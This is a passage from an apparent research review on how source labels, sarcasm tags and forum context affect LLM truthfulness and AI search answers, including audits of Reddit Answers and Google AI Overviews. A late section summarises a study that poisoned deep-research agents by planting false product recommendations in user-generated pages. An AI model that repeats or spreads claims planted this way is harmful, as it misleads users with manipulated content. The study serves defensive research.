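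Even if the gain is real, the source may not have caused it. The Reddit and FAQ labels differ in source, content and stability. Two pairs in the table change only the source. Changing X to 4chan raised the score by 0.32 points, and changing official documentation to an official FAQ raised it by 2.50. Documentation and FAQs are both respectable sources, so reliability is a poor explanation for the second difference. An FAQ looks more like TruthfulQA than documentation does, and the model may have done better because the format matched.

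Li, Cai and Shen also trained models with one part of the label missing and tested them without any label in the prompt. Removing the source lowered the TruthfulQA score from 36.61 to 36.32, a difference well within the sampling error. Removing the stability label raised it to 37.87. The source label therefore did little to make the model more truthful when the prompt had no label. These tests don't show which part of the FAQ label mattered in the prompt, because none of their prompts included it.

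A better experiment would vary one part of the label at a time. For example, a developer could create eight labels by combining two sources, Reddit and an official publication, with two kinds of content and two levels of stability. Testing them requires no further training. If the source matters, the official label should score higher in all four pairs that differ only in source. The developer should also test the labels on a model trained without them, because an address containing "fact check" raised the score of such a model too in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

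Differences in testing could also change scores by more than some of the effects of source labels. Gao and colleagues reported a TruthfulQA score of 38.5 for MeCo, while Li, Cai and Shen got 36.33 for what appears to be the same released model. That 2.2-point difference is larger than the effect of the Reddit label, although the two groups' scores on other shared tests were mostly within half a point of each other.

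KoCo's labels didn't consistently improve TruthfulQA scores in smaller models trained from scratch either. They raised the score from 43.42 to 48.28 in a 300-million-parameter model trained on 8 billion tokens, but lowered it from 49.57 to 43.54 in a 600-million-parameter model and from 41.63 to 39.52 in a longer run of the 300-million-parameter model. All these scores are higher than the 36.61 that the much better-trained 1.6-billion-parameter model got without a label in the prompt, which is another reason not to treat a high score as proof of reliable knowledge.

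On 1,024 new documents, the model predicted the text better with the correct label than with a random one, by about 0.04 bits per token. This is good evidence that it learned to associate labels with kinds of text, but not that it gives true answers.

The bigger problem for jokes is that the list of categories includes opinion, discussion and fiction, but not humor or satire. A post on r/askscience and a parody on r/shittyaskscience could both be labeled "Community" and "Discussion". The copy of The Onion's rocks article on ResFrac's website might even be labeled "Industry", because the labeling model is given a company's web address. That label would make the satire look more reliable than it would unlabeled. The published instructions let the labeling model use categories beyond the examples, so it might sometimes write "satire". However, Li, Cai and Shen did not test whether it recognizes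 jokes.

### Subreddit, score and joke labels

No published study appears to have labeled training documents by subreddit, score or joke status to measure the effect on truthfulness. Some studies have done parts of this experiment.

| Study | Subreddit in the label | Score or joke status in the label | Truthfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | Yes, for selected subreddits | No | No |
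| Gao and colleagues | Only in the full-address version | No | Yes |
| Both studies by Fan and colleagues | Only within full addresses | No | No |
| Li, Cai and Shen | No | No | Yes |

The version of MeCo that uses full web addresses comes closest to testing source labels on forum comments, but its few Reddit pages were mixed with the rest of the web, and TruthfulQA mostly tests misconceptions rather than jokes. The MeCo results therefore can't show what would happen if a developer labeled a large collection of forum comments.

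A suitable experiment would train several models on the same archived comments. One model would be trained without labels, one with subreddit names, and others with the subreddit's joke rate or the comment's score relative to the rest of its thread. Another would be trained with randomly assigned subreddit names, to measure the effect of simply having a label. All the models would finish with the same stage of training on unlabeled text.

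The test could use questions from unseen threads that contain both sincere answers and jokes, as in a comparison of thread formats. The developer would compare the total probability the model assigns to the known jokes without a label and with the label of a sincere community. A separate test should measure accuracy, since a label that reduces jokes may leave honest mistakes.

The experiment would need many more questions than TruthfulQA has. If scores are near 36% and errors are independent, detecting a two-point difference 80% of the time would take about 9,000 questions at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the models question by question could reduce that number. A large forum archive should contain enough suitable threads, but most of the cost would be paying people to read them and decide which answers were jokes.

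## How models use source and tone cues in retrieved text

Adding a retrieved comment's community name, date and replies to the prompt helps only if the extra text changes the model's answer in the right direction. Researchers have tested two kinds of cue, a passage's tone and the source named beside it.

### Sarcastic passages

Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, tested how well models answer questions from sarcastic text. They took questions from Natural Questions, a standard test that comes with Wikipedia passages, and gave each model the ten passages that a search component ranked highest. Other language models rewrote passages sarcastically. Some rewrites kept the facts, while others changed them, including the correct answer if the passage contained it. The researchers built three test sets:

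- In the accurate set, a sarcastic but factually correct version replaced every passage.
- In the hand-placed set, a false sarcastic passage came just before each of the first two correct passages. Accurate sarcastic versions also replaced a fifth of the passages that lacked the answer.
- In the searched set, the researchers added the false sarcastic passages to the document collection and let the search component choose.

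They then tried three remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that the text was emotional internet writing, with an instruction to consider what the writers meant. The second was an "intent tag" beside each passage that marked it as sarcastic or not. In the third, a separate model rewrote the passages in neutral language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the four models.

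| Model and method | Original passages | Accurate set | Hand-placed set | Searched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary prompt | 45.6 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| With warning and tags | 49.0 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| With neutral rewriting too | 48.1 | 50.7 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, ordinary prompt | 50.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 | 46.2 |
| With warning and tags | 47.6 | 46.4 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| With neutral rewriting too | 50.7 | 52.3 | 47.2 | 48.1 |
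| Mistral Large, ordinary prompt | 46.4 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| With warning and tags | 47.0 | 46.7 | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| With neutral rewriting too | 46.6 | 45.9 | 43.4 | 44.7 |

Sarcasm alone did little harm. With the ordinary prompt, the four models' average fell only from 47.3% to 46.9% when every passage was sarcastic but accurate, compared with about 43% on the two sets with false passages.

The warning and tags helped the smaller Llama model a lot and the Mistral models slightly. The paper's text also reports a gain for the larger Llama model, but its results table shows that model losing two to three points on every set. Developers should therefore test such a warning on the model that will use it.

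Reichman and colleagues also tested the warning and the tags separately on the smaller Llama model. The warning alone raised accuracy by 4.4 points on the hand-placed set, but also by 3.6 points on the original passages, which contained no sarcasm, so most of the gain may come from something other than recognizing sarcasm. The tags alone made almost no difference when the passages were accurate, but they raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the hand-placed set and 1.6 on the searched set. These gains, though small, are better evidence that a tone label can help a model discount a false passage.

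With the ordinary prompt, putting each correct passage before the false one raised accuracy on the hand-placed set from 41.4% to 45.5%. The warning alone produced the same increase, and combining the two raised accuracy to 51.3%. Moving the tag from before a passage to after it added about 0.6 points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from the hand-placed set.

Sarcastic passages made up about 4.5% of the enlarged collection but between 9.7% and 16.2% of the search component's top results, depending on the search method. Language models had written all of these passages, so the search methods may have favored machine-written text rather than sarcasm. A classifier trained on Reddit sarcasm separated the sarcastic passages from the others 96.9% of the time. Detectors usually do far worse on real forum comments, so tags for human jokes would contain many more mistakes.

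### Making the text neutral

The neutral rewrites came from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had fine-tuned to change a text's tone but keep its facts. In one of their examples, a Reddit user had written "how dare you lie about Glorious Best Buy, that computer is only $1999.99", and the model turned this into "The price of the Glorious Best Buy computer is $1999.99." The rewrite keeps the price but loses the mockery, so it reads like a product listing. The same treatment would turn "Paint the tips green. /s" into ordinary gardening advice.

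In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) compared neutral rewriting with the warning and tags alone, using the two Llama 2 models and two Qwen2 models. Neutral rewriting raised the average score by 2.8 points on the accurate set and changed it by less than half a point on the two sets with false passages. They conclude that neutral language made passages easier to understand but did not help the models use sarcasm as a sign of deception.

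The small change on the false passages also suggests that these models made little use of the sarcasm. If sarcasm had made them less likely to rely on false passages, removing it should have lowered their scores. The smaller Llama model did lose 3.1 points on the hand-placed set, but the larger one gained 4.5. A direct test would change only the tone of the false passages, from sarcastic to neutral, and compare the scores.

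All of these models are now old, and Natural Questions has little in common with a request for advice. The newer *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) instead tests whether models can explain satirical news from Australia and the United States. Given an article about a man and his ice cream carton, the models named the man as the target of the satire and missed what the article was mocking. Roughly half of the scores for identifying the target reflected similar failures, and one of these answers still got 4 out of 5 for its explanation. A model can therefore write a convincing account of why a text is satire without understanding the joke. But a system that gives advice has an easier task, since it only has to recognize that the text isn't serious.

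### When sources disagree

A source label can influence a model even when the passages have the same tone. Schuster and colleagues measured this with pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured

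source preference = *P*(*A* | sources shown) − *P*(*A* | no sources shown)

where *P*(*A*) is the probability that the model chooses the value in the first table. They used each pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first table would cancel out.

All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one without. When both tables had sources, the models overall favored governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. The invented social media names were styled like Reddit's suggested usernames, such as "@GrantedMortal7505", so most forum posts would rank near the bottom. Within a source type, the models favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

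Repetition reversed this order. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government against the conflicting version from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift toward it, in points |
|---|---|
| Two tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 |

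Repeating one user's table had almost as much effect as adding a second user, although the repetition provided no new evidence. When a single table named both users, the models still favored the government's version. How the claim was presented therefore mattered much more than how many people agreed with it. After the glue answer became famous, a search could easily have returned several pages with the same recipe. Pasting each copy into the prompt would have made the joke more persuasive to the model.

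Telling models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a government and a social media user disagreed, and raised the preference for the government from 3.4 points to 9.1. Most developers can get much of this benefit by removing duplicates before they build the prompt.

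The experiment used equally plausible facts that no model could have learned in training. A model's other knowledge would help it judge advice about a fern, because cola is a less plausible treatment than wet pebbles. A convincing joke about an obscure machine is closer to what the experiment tested.

### Judging a source and using the judgment

A preference for official sources isn't the same as an ability to tell good sources from bad ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested that ability with 132 news websites whose reliability outside organizations had rated. The procedure had three steps:

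1. Ask the model a question with a numerical answer, such as the share of Americans who held some opinion in 1973.
2. Tell it that a particular website gave a different answer, and ask what it thinks now.
3. Record how far the answer moved.

A model that takes reliability into account should shift its answer more when a claim comes from a more reliable source. Across 13 models, including GPT-5, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the website's reliability was only 0.03. The correlation with the website's popularity was also tiny, at 0.07. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sources. Presenting the claim as a retrieved snippet didn't help the two models tested this way.

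Another version of the prompt told the model to rate the source's reliability from 0 to 1 and then change its answer accordingly. This made it possible to separate two failures:

- The model may misjudge the source. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside ratings.
- It may also fail to apply its own judgment. The changes in its answers had a correlation of 0.46 with its own ratings, well short of 1.

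With both failures present, the changes correlated with the outside ratings at 0.09, which is better than 0.03 but still very low.

If the outside rating affects the answer only through the model's own rating, and the relationships are roughly linear, the correlation between the outside rating and the answer should be about 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19. Making the model's ratings perfect would raise this to 0.46, and making it use its existing ratings perfectly would raise it to 0.41, so either fix alone would still leave a large gap.

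The actual figure, 0.09, is less than half of 0.19. One possible reason is that the website's claim came before the request for a rating in the prompt. A claim the model found plausible might have led it both to rate the source highly and to move its answer, which would inflate the 0.46. The 0.41 also comes from comparing ratings by source, which may hide variation between questions.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by having a model rate the source before it sees the passage. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, asked five models to rate websites by "authority", which they measured with PageRank, a score based on links from other important sites. When the models scored ten websites together, they did better with the domain names alone than with text from the pages. Including the text lowered the rank correlation with PageRank from 0.74 to 0.63 for Qwen3 32B and from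 0.66 to 0.27 for Llama 3 8B.

PageRank is a poor measure for forums because every subreddit shares the same domain and a famous joke can attract many links. A developer could instead give the model a figure for how often each community's posts are jokes, so that it wouldn't have to infer what r/shittyaskscience is like.

### Advice with a reliability of 0%

If a model's own guesses about sources are unreliable, the prompt could state how reliable each source is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* using four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt described a predictor that was right with probability *r* and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. It then gave the predictor's choice.

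If an option is correct, the predictor names it with probability *r*. If the option is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − *r*)/3. By Bayes' rule, hearing the prediction should change the option's odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × 3*r*/(1 − *r*)

At 25%, the predictor is no better than chance and the odds shouldn't change. At 0%, it is always wrong, so a model that accepts the description should rule the option out.

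The table shows how often two small models chose the option the predictor named. The second column gives the formula's result for a single option that starts at 49%. It is only a guide, because the tested options started at many different percentages.

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule, starting at 49% | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction shown | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 73% | 79% |
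| 5% | 13% | 71% | 84% |
| 25% | 49% | 72% | 85% |
| 50% | 74% | 72% | 87% |
| 95% | 98% | 75% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 78% | 96% |

Both models moved strongly toward advice that the prompt described as always wrong. Raising the advice's stated accuracy from 0% to 100% changed Gemma's results by less than five percentage points. Merely naming an option had a much larger effect.

Other descriptions of the source had more influence. "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" typically multiplied the odds of that option by 8 to 11. Attributing the answer to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still raised the odds on average, but only by a factor of about 1.5. The models moved away from an option only when a professor said it was *not* the answer.

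Guo and colleagues also placed the advice in an imitation of a retrieved question-and-answer page, which is similar to retrieved forum text. Of the 400 suggested answers, 388 were wrong. The page typically multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by between 7 and 39, depending on the model and on whether the advice came from a professor or a dog. Adding a warning that the page was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer reduced the multiplier to between 3 and 8, so the models would still have done better without the page.

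These models have only a few billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, provides some encouraging evidence from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt showed 20 weeks of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, along with the outcomes. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six models had more confidence in the better forecaster's new predictions, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale.

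Most of the models also trusted the forecaster's explanations of other local events, such as a fever blamed on goat pens, but they gave almost no weight to explanations that involved spirits. Their trust therefore depended on the subject, which would be useful on a forum where someone may know a lot about ferns but nothing about tax law.

The two studies differ in several ways besides model size. Guan showed the model the evidence behind each source's reputation and let it compare two people, while the other study's prompt gave a single percentage. Neither study tested jokes, but the contrast is a reason to show a model the correction or the laughter below a comment instead of a reliability score alone.

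### Dates, confidence scores and format

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, added fields in stages to test which ones improve answers. They started with ordinary passages, then split them into single facts in JSON, a data format. Next they added the dates each fact was valid from and to, then confidence scores and notes about disagreements between sources, and finally the source's address and related details. The prompt named these fields but contained no instructions for using them.

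The table shows results for two of their six tests. One covers facts that change over time, such as which team a player belonged to in a given year, and the other requires combining several facts. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Step | Facts that change over time | Combining several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 0.717 | 0.315 |
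| Single facts in JSON | −0.008 | −0.078 |
| Add dates of validity | +0.220 | −0.013 |
| Add confidence and disagreements | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| Add source details | −0.011 | +0.049 |

Dates helped a lot when the model only had to pick the fact that was valid at the right time. On another test, which required reading about a series of events, models scored lower with the dates and JSON than with ordinary passages. Source details helped on the second test in the table, but about 40% of that gain came from removing a distracting identifier. When researchers told models to use the confidence scores, the models did so correctly but still gave worse answers.

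Forums normally record when advice was posted, but not how long it stayed valid. The date is still worth showing for advice about visa rules or software, though the model has to infer whether that advice has expired.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that Markdown, a simple text format with headings and lists, worked at least as well as JSON and used 33% to 46% fewer tokens. A developer can therefore label a forum passage with a few readable lines instead of copying the site's whole data record into the prompt.

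### Dropping a passage or labeling it

When a passage is probably a joke, leaving it out is often the safest choice. Yao and colleagues tested filtering on 120 yes-or-no questions, each with ten web pages of varying authority. Choosing pages by authority gave more accurate answers than choosing them by relevance or apparent usefulness. This supports filtering by source, although the pages were not forum jokes.

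The decision depends on the chance of a joke and on what happens if the model uses it. Let *p* be the chance that the passage is a joke, *B* the benefit of using it if it is sincere, and *H* the harm of using it if it is a joke. Let *g* be how often the model uses such a passage when it is sincere, and *f* how often when it is a joke. Keeping the passage is worthwhile if

*p*/(1 − *p*) < (*g*/*f*) × (*B*/*H*)

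Suppose following a joke does ten times as much harm as following sincere advice does good. If the model uses jokes and sincere comments equally often, *g*/*f* is 1 and the developer should drop any passage with more than about a 9% chance of being a joke. The earlier estimate for deadpan advice in the fern forum was 24%, so the developer should drop the cola comment. It would be worth keeping only if the model used jokes less than about a third as often as sincere comments.

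A general label such as "this forum contains jokes" may not raise the ratio between *g* and *f*, because it could make the model less willing to use any comment from the forum, which lowers both in the same proportion. To raise the ratio, the label has to help the model tell this joke from a sincere comment. The replies are more likely to do that, because they respond to this particular comment.

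If other passages already answer the question, *B* is small and dropping the comment does little harm. A developer should keep the comment when the user asks about the joke itself, or when the thread contains the only available warning about a dangerous practice. A developer who drops a comment should also drop its replies, because they can mislead on their own.

### A labeled forum passage

The cola comment and its reply look like this when a pipeline retrieves only their words:

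```
Give it half a cup of flat cola on Sundays. Mine has never looked better. Mine will only drink diet.
```

If the developer decides to keep the comment, a labeled version might look like this, with an invented date:

```
### Comment from a forum for fern owners
- **Posted:** 12 April 2023
- **Question:** Why are my fern's tips going brown?
- **Comment:** Give it half a cup of flat cola on Sundays. Mine has never looked better.
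- **Reply from another user:** Mine will only drink diet.
- **Note:** The reply plays along, so the comment is probably a joke. Do not recommend cola.
```

The note gives a conclusion about the advice instead of a reliability percentage because the small models responded to a direct "not" but hardly at all to low percentages. A separate program or model would have to write the note and could get the conclusion wrong.

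The labeled version leaves out the score because models gave more weight to popular sources in two of the experiments and might trust a high score too much. The developer can still use scores to choose and order passages. The labeled version also leaves out the username, because Schuster and colleagues found that most models slightly favored people with academic titles, and a model might mistake the "dr" in dr_spore for one.

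Researchers have tested some of these choices, but mostly on encyclopedia text, news sites or invented facts.

| Choice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Merge repeated copies into one passage | Tested on 13 models with invented facts, with a large effect |
| Put the most trustworthy passage first | Tested on Llama 2 7B with sarcastic Wikipedia text |
| Filter out weak sources | Tested on web pages, using links as the measure of authority |
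| Use Markdown instead of JSON | Tested, with equal or better answers |
| Show dates | Periods of validity tested, with mixed results; posting dates untested |
| Mark a passage as sarcastic | Tested on Llama 2 7B, with a small benefit |
| Put the label after the passage | Tested on Llama 2 7B, with little difference |
| Ask the model to rate the source first | Tested on 13 models, with a small benefit |
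| Rewrite the passage in neutral language | Tested; helped with accurate sarcasm but not with false passages |
| Show the community name, replies or a note about the joke | Untested on forum jokes |
| Leave out the score and username | Untested |

A developer can test the last two rows with a few hundred human-labeled threads. The model should answer each question with no forum passage, with the bare comment, and with the comment plus each extra field. The test needs both jokes and sincere comments, and some of the sincere ones should carry a note that wrongly calls them jokes. Counting how often the model adopts each kind of comment gives direct estimates of *g* and *f*. With 400 comments of each kind, the standard error of either rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

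## What AI search services do with forum threads

Laboratory tests of source cues skip most of what a commercial search service does before its model starts writing, such as choosing threads and picking comments from them. The service also decides how much of each source to show the user. Reddit Answers is a well-documented example because outside researchers have matched its answers to the original threads. Reddit introduced it in December 2024 as a faster way to find "human perspectives". When a user asks a question, the service searches posts and comments across Reddit and writes a single answer with quotations and links.

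### How the Reddit Answers audit worked

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, traced 30,000 of these answers back to their sources. They chose 20 subreddits where people seek advice or support about subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. Ten were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were smaller, with a median of 210,000. The researchers then took four steps:

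1. They collected posts from August 2025 to July 2026 and had a small language model keep the ones that asked for advice, support or information.
2. The model turned each post into a short question. Half of the posts ran to more than 162 words, and Reddit Answers refused about three quarters of them when the researchers submitted the full text.
3. They kept 500 questions from each subreddit, 10,000 in all, and submitted each one three times, about five hours apart.
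4. They downloaded every thread that the answers listed as a source. This gave them 337,690 threads from 8,590 communities, with 14.68 million comments.

The audit measured how formal, warm, personal or toxic the comments were, but not whether they were true or whether their authors meant them. The first step removed posts that were mainly jokes, and none of the 20 subreddits is a joke community. The replies and the threads from other communities could still contain jokes, but nobody labeled them.

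Two runs of the same question listed exactly the same threads 41.8% of the time for questions from the large subreddits and 24.6% of the time for questions from the smaller ones. When the threads were the same, the text of the answer usually was too, so most of the variation came from the search rather than the writing.

Anyone testing whether such a service picks up jokes therefore has to ask each question several times. If the search finds a misleading thread in one run out of three, a single test will miss it 67% of the time, while ten independent tests will all miss it about 2% of the time.

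### Which comments reach the answer

Goyal and colleagues compared the comments that Reddit Answers listed or quoted with other comments in the same threads. The typical chosen comment scored higher than about 91% of its thread, compared with a median of about 45% for the comments passed over. Of the chosen comments, 92% replied directly to the post, compared with 53% of all comments. The chosen comments also came earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest.

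The next table shows how each feature changed a comment's odds of being chosen. For features that vary by degree, it compares comments one standard deviation apart.

| Feature of the comment | Odds of being chosen multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Higher score within the thread | 2.88 |
| Contains a link to another site | 2.25 |
| Replies directly to the post | 1.97 |
| Longer | 1.79 |
| More formal | 1.49 |
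| More about personal experience | 0.79 |
| Marked controversial by Reddit | 0.74 |
| Posted later | 0.73 |
| Official comment by a moderator | 0.01 |

In effect, the service uses votes to select comments. The audit can't show whether the service reads the score itself, because a comment that answers the question directly may both attract votes and suit the search. But the link between score and selection was almost as strong among direct replies to the post alone, which makes this explanation less likely to account for the whole link.

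Votes are weak evidence of accuracy, as the study of security code on Stack Overflow showed, but they offer some protection against jokes that readers disliked or ignored. Of the chosen comments, 0.53% had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments. In the fern thread, the cola advice had the lowest score, so a service that chose comments this way would probably leave it out. The joke about green paint had the second-highest score and would be more likely to be included.

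The preference for direct replies tends to leave out laughter and corrections, which usually appear further down. A service that quotes the cola advice will probably omit dr_spore's answer to it. Official moderator comments almost never appear in the answer either. Many are probably routine notices, but the same preference would exclude a moderator's warning about dangerous advice.

Formal style also helps a comment get chosen, which may favor deadpan jokes. Part of this preference comes from Reddit's voters, who favor formal comments too. Accounting for a comment's score, position and timing removed about half of the link between formality and selection.

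The preference for links is more promising because it may keep the kind of correction that some training pipelines delete. But the audit did not check where the links led or whether they supported the advice.

### Several communities in one answer

A typical answer drew on about seven communities. Only 17.7% of the retrieved posts came from the question's original subreddit. For questions from smaller subreddits, the share was 15.7%, and roughly two thirds of the retrieved posts came from larger subreddits. A question from r/auslegal, a forum about Australian law, could therefore get an answer based mostly on threads from bigger forums with different rules.

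Mixing comments from different communities makes a community's joke rate harder to use. Someone who asks a legal question through Reddit Answers may get comments from communities that reward humor, even though r/legaladvice does not.

Drawing on other communities can be useful, since the best answer may be somewhere the user would never have looked. Goyal and colleagues tested whether better matches explained the mixing of communities. They scored how close each retrieved post was in meaning to the question, with 1 as a perfect match. The post that inspired the question averaged 0.79, while the best retrieved post averaged 0.72. But the comparison favors the original post, because a model wrote the question from it. A fairer test would have people judge which threads answer the question best.

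The service found that original post for 35.7% of the questions from large subreddits and 42.6% of those from smaller ones. Votes mattered here too, with a doubling of the post's score raising the odds of finding it by about 16% in the large subreddits and 11% in the smaller ones.

### Personal accounts rewritten as general advice

Reddit Answers uses less first-person and past-tense language than the comments it quotes. In a sample of 1,000 questions, first-person words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers, and past-tense language fell from 2.7% to 0.9%. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered the same questions using web search, first-person words made up 0.3% and 0.9% of their text, respectively. Language models in general seem to use few first-person words, but Reddit Answers used the fewest of the three.

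Some of this change is appropriate, since a search service is reporting other people's experiences. An answer without first-person words can still show that a claim comes from one person, as in "One user's fern improved after a dose of cola", or it can drop that information, as in "Flat cola can improve a fern's appearance". The counts can't distinguish these two kinds of rewriting, so they don't show how often the answers omit a claim's origin.

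Hedging words rose by 17% from the comments to the answers, and words expressing certainty fell by 14%. But a measure of toxicity fell by 87% and swearing by 95%, so readers lose some of the rudeness that might have suggested a commenter was trolling.

The audit also checked 2,000 claims from the answers against the comments behind them. One automated checker found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, another found 11.0% unsupported, and 8.7% were unsupported according to both. The true rate is uncertain because the checkers often disagreed and the first is right only about 77% of the time on a standard test. A claim counted as supported if a comment backed it up, so a faithful repetition of the glue recipe would have passed.

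Users can still see a good deal of context if they look for it. Each quotation in an answer carries the subreddit's name and a link to the comment. A panel headed "Generated from these posts" lists the source threads with their scores and numbers of comments. Those scores are votes on the opening posts, so users have to open the thread to see how people received the quoted comment or whether anyone laughed.

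Researchers could use the same data to check whether quoted comments were sincere, by drawing 1,000 of them at random and having people label each one with the whole thread in view. If they found ten jokes, the 95% Wilson interval for the joke rate would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. They would also need to record how the answer presented each joke, because an answer can quote a joke without recommending it.

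### What Google changed after the glue answer

In late May 2024, Google blamed the glue advice on "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums" and described the rocks question as a "data void", a subject with little good material online. Almost nobody had searched for it before the screenshots spread, and one of the few pages that addressed it was the reposted satire.

The company announced more than a dozen technical changes. It said that it had:

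- improved its detection of nonsensical questions that shouldn't get an AI Overview
- limited the use of satire and humor
- limited user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice
- restricted AI Overviews for kinds of questions where they weren't helping.

Google did not explain how it recognizes satire or how strict the limits are. It said AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays text from a web page, but gave no accuracy figure for either. It reported policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries, but that figure covers harmful or obscene content and is little help in judging how common ordinary bad advice is.

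Measurements from 2026 are consistent with the promise to limit user-generated content. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April and collected 7,583 Overviews. Sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit accounted for 14.2% of the links cited in the Overviews, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of results. Reddit alone accounted for 0.87% of the links in the Overviews, or about 530.

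The gap doesn't prove that the 2024 changes worked, because the researchers had no comparable earlier data. It also appeared in all 19 subject categories, including sports, so it may reflect a general preference for other sources rather than a safeguard against misleading advice. Half the searches were about sports, where few people need practical tips from a forum. Reddit's share could be much higher for questions about cooking or repairs.

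The same study found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in the Overviews. It excluded Reddit and other social sites from this check because their pages were hard to collect automatically. Some of the 11% may therefore have been supported by an excluded page, and the study doesn't measure how accurately Google represents forum posts.

Google has since made forum sources more visible. In May 2026, it announced that AI responses would include previews of public discussions, along with a creator's name, handle or community name (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). In the company's example, someone asking how to photograph the northern lights sees quotations from a photography forum and can click through to the full conversation. The quotations keep the commenter's wording, and the community name restores one of the most useful signs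 of whether a comment is sincere.

A joke from Reddit would look more reliable if Google's AI search quoted it under the heading "Expert Advice". That heading appeared in Google's sample screenshot, according to Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice*. Google later clarified that the title varies, and MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026) gives "Community Perspectives" as another example. MediaPost's *Google AI Search Scours Social For 'Experts'* notes that Google did not make clear how it decides who is an expert. None of the changes announced in May adds votes, replies or a label for humor.

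Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has objected to AI summaries of the site, saying that people "don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit" (Bell, 2026, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*), although Reddit offers summaries itself through Reddit Answers. Schwartz (2026) reported in November, in *Reddit Continues To Decline*, that Reddit has been appearing for fewer searches on Google. This may reduce how often AI Overviews use Reddit, since they depend partly on Google's ordinary rankings.

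### False posts in research reports

Deep-research agents run many web searches for one question and combine the results in a long report. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that this often doesn't protect the agents from a single bad comment.

The researchers gave agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including investments, restaurants and antivirus software. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of what three open-source agents retrieved and 12.1% of the citations in reports by Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent. The same few pages kept appearing for different questions on a topic, so one misleading page could affect many reports.

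Zhang and colleagues then tested what happened when such a page included a false recommendation. They altered copies of search results and left the real websites unchanged. When a search returned the altered page, 30% to 53% of the reports mentioned the invented product or business, depending on the topic, the agent and how much of the page it read. In a separate test with questions about dietary supplements, the agents recommended a made-up compound 10% of the time.

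These results concern deliberate promotion rather than humor, and the researchers did not test the altered pages on commercial agents. Still, the results show that an agent may repeat a claim that makes up only a small part of what it reads. A community label would not help much against this kind of falsehood, because someone can post it in a serious forum in a sincere tone.

Removing all user-generated pages stopped the false recommendations but made the reports worse. Simple checks for unusual text did not reliably catch the false recommendations. Forum moderators can help. One supplements community changed its moderation after realizing people were posting there to influence AI answers.

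### How ChatGPT uses Reddit

The evidence on ChatGPT is weaker. Most of it comes from companies that help businesses appear in AI answers. These companies submit or collect large numbers of prompts and count the links in the responses. Their figures for Reddit have changed abruptly, and the figures for one period conflict.

*Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from roughly 10% to about 2% in September 2025. But figures from another company, Profound, show only a small decline between June and October (Axios, *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore*, 2025). Profound's later data, published by the marketing firm Foundation, show a steep rise in the spring of 2026. Promptwatch, a third source of tracking data, then recorded a collapse in August (Axios, *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*, 2026).

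| Period | Source of the figures | Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations |
|---|---|---|
| June to October 2025 | Profound | 1.8%, falling to 1.2% |
| September 2025 | Klonick and DiResta | About 10%, falling to about 2% |
| Early January 2026 | Profound | About 4% |
| 11 March 2026 | Profound | 2.1% |
| Late May 2026 | Profound | 8.5% |
| 18 July to 7 August 2026 | Promptwatch | 3.83% |
| 14 to 17 August 2026 | Promptwatch | 0.52% |

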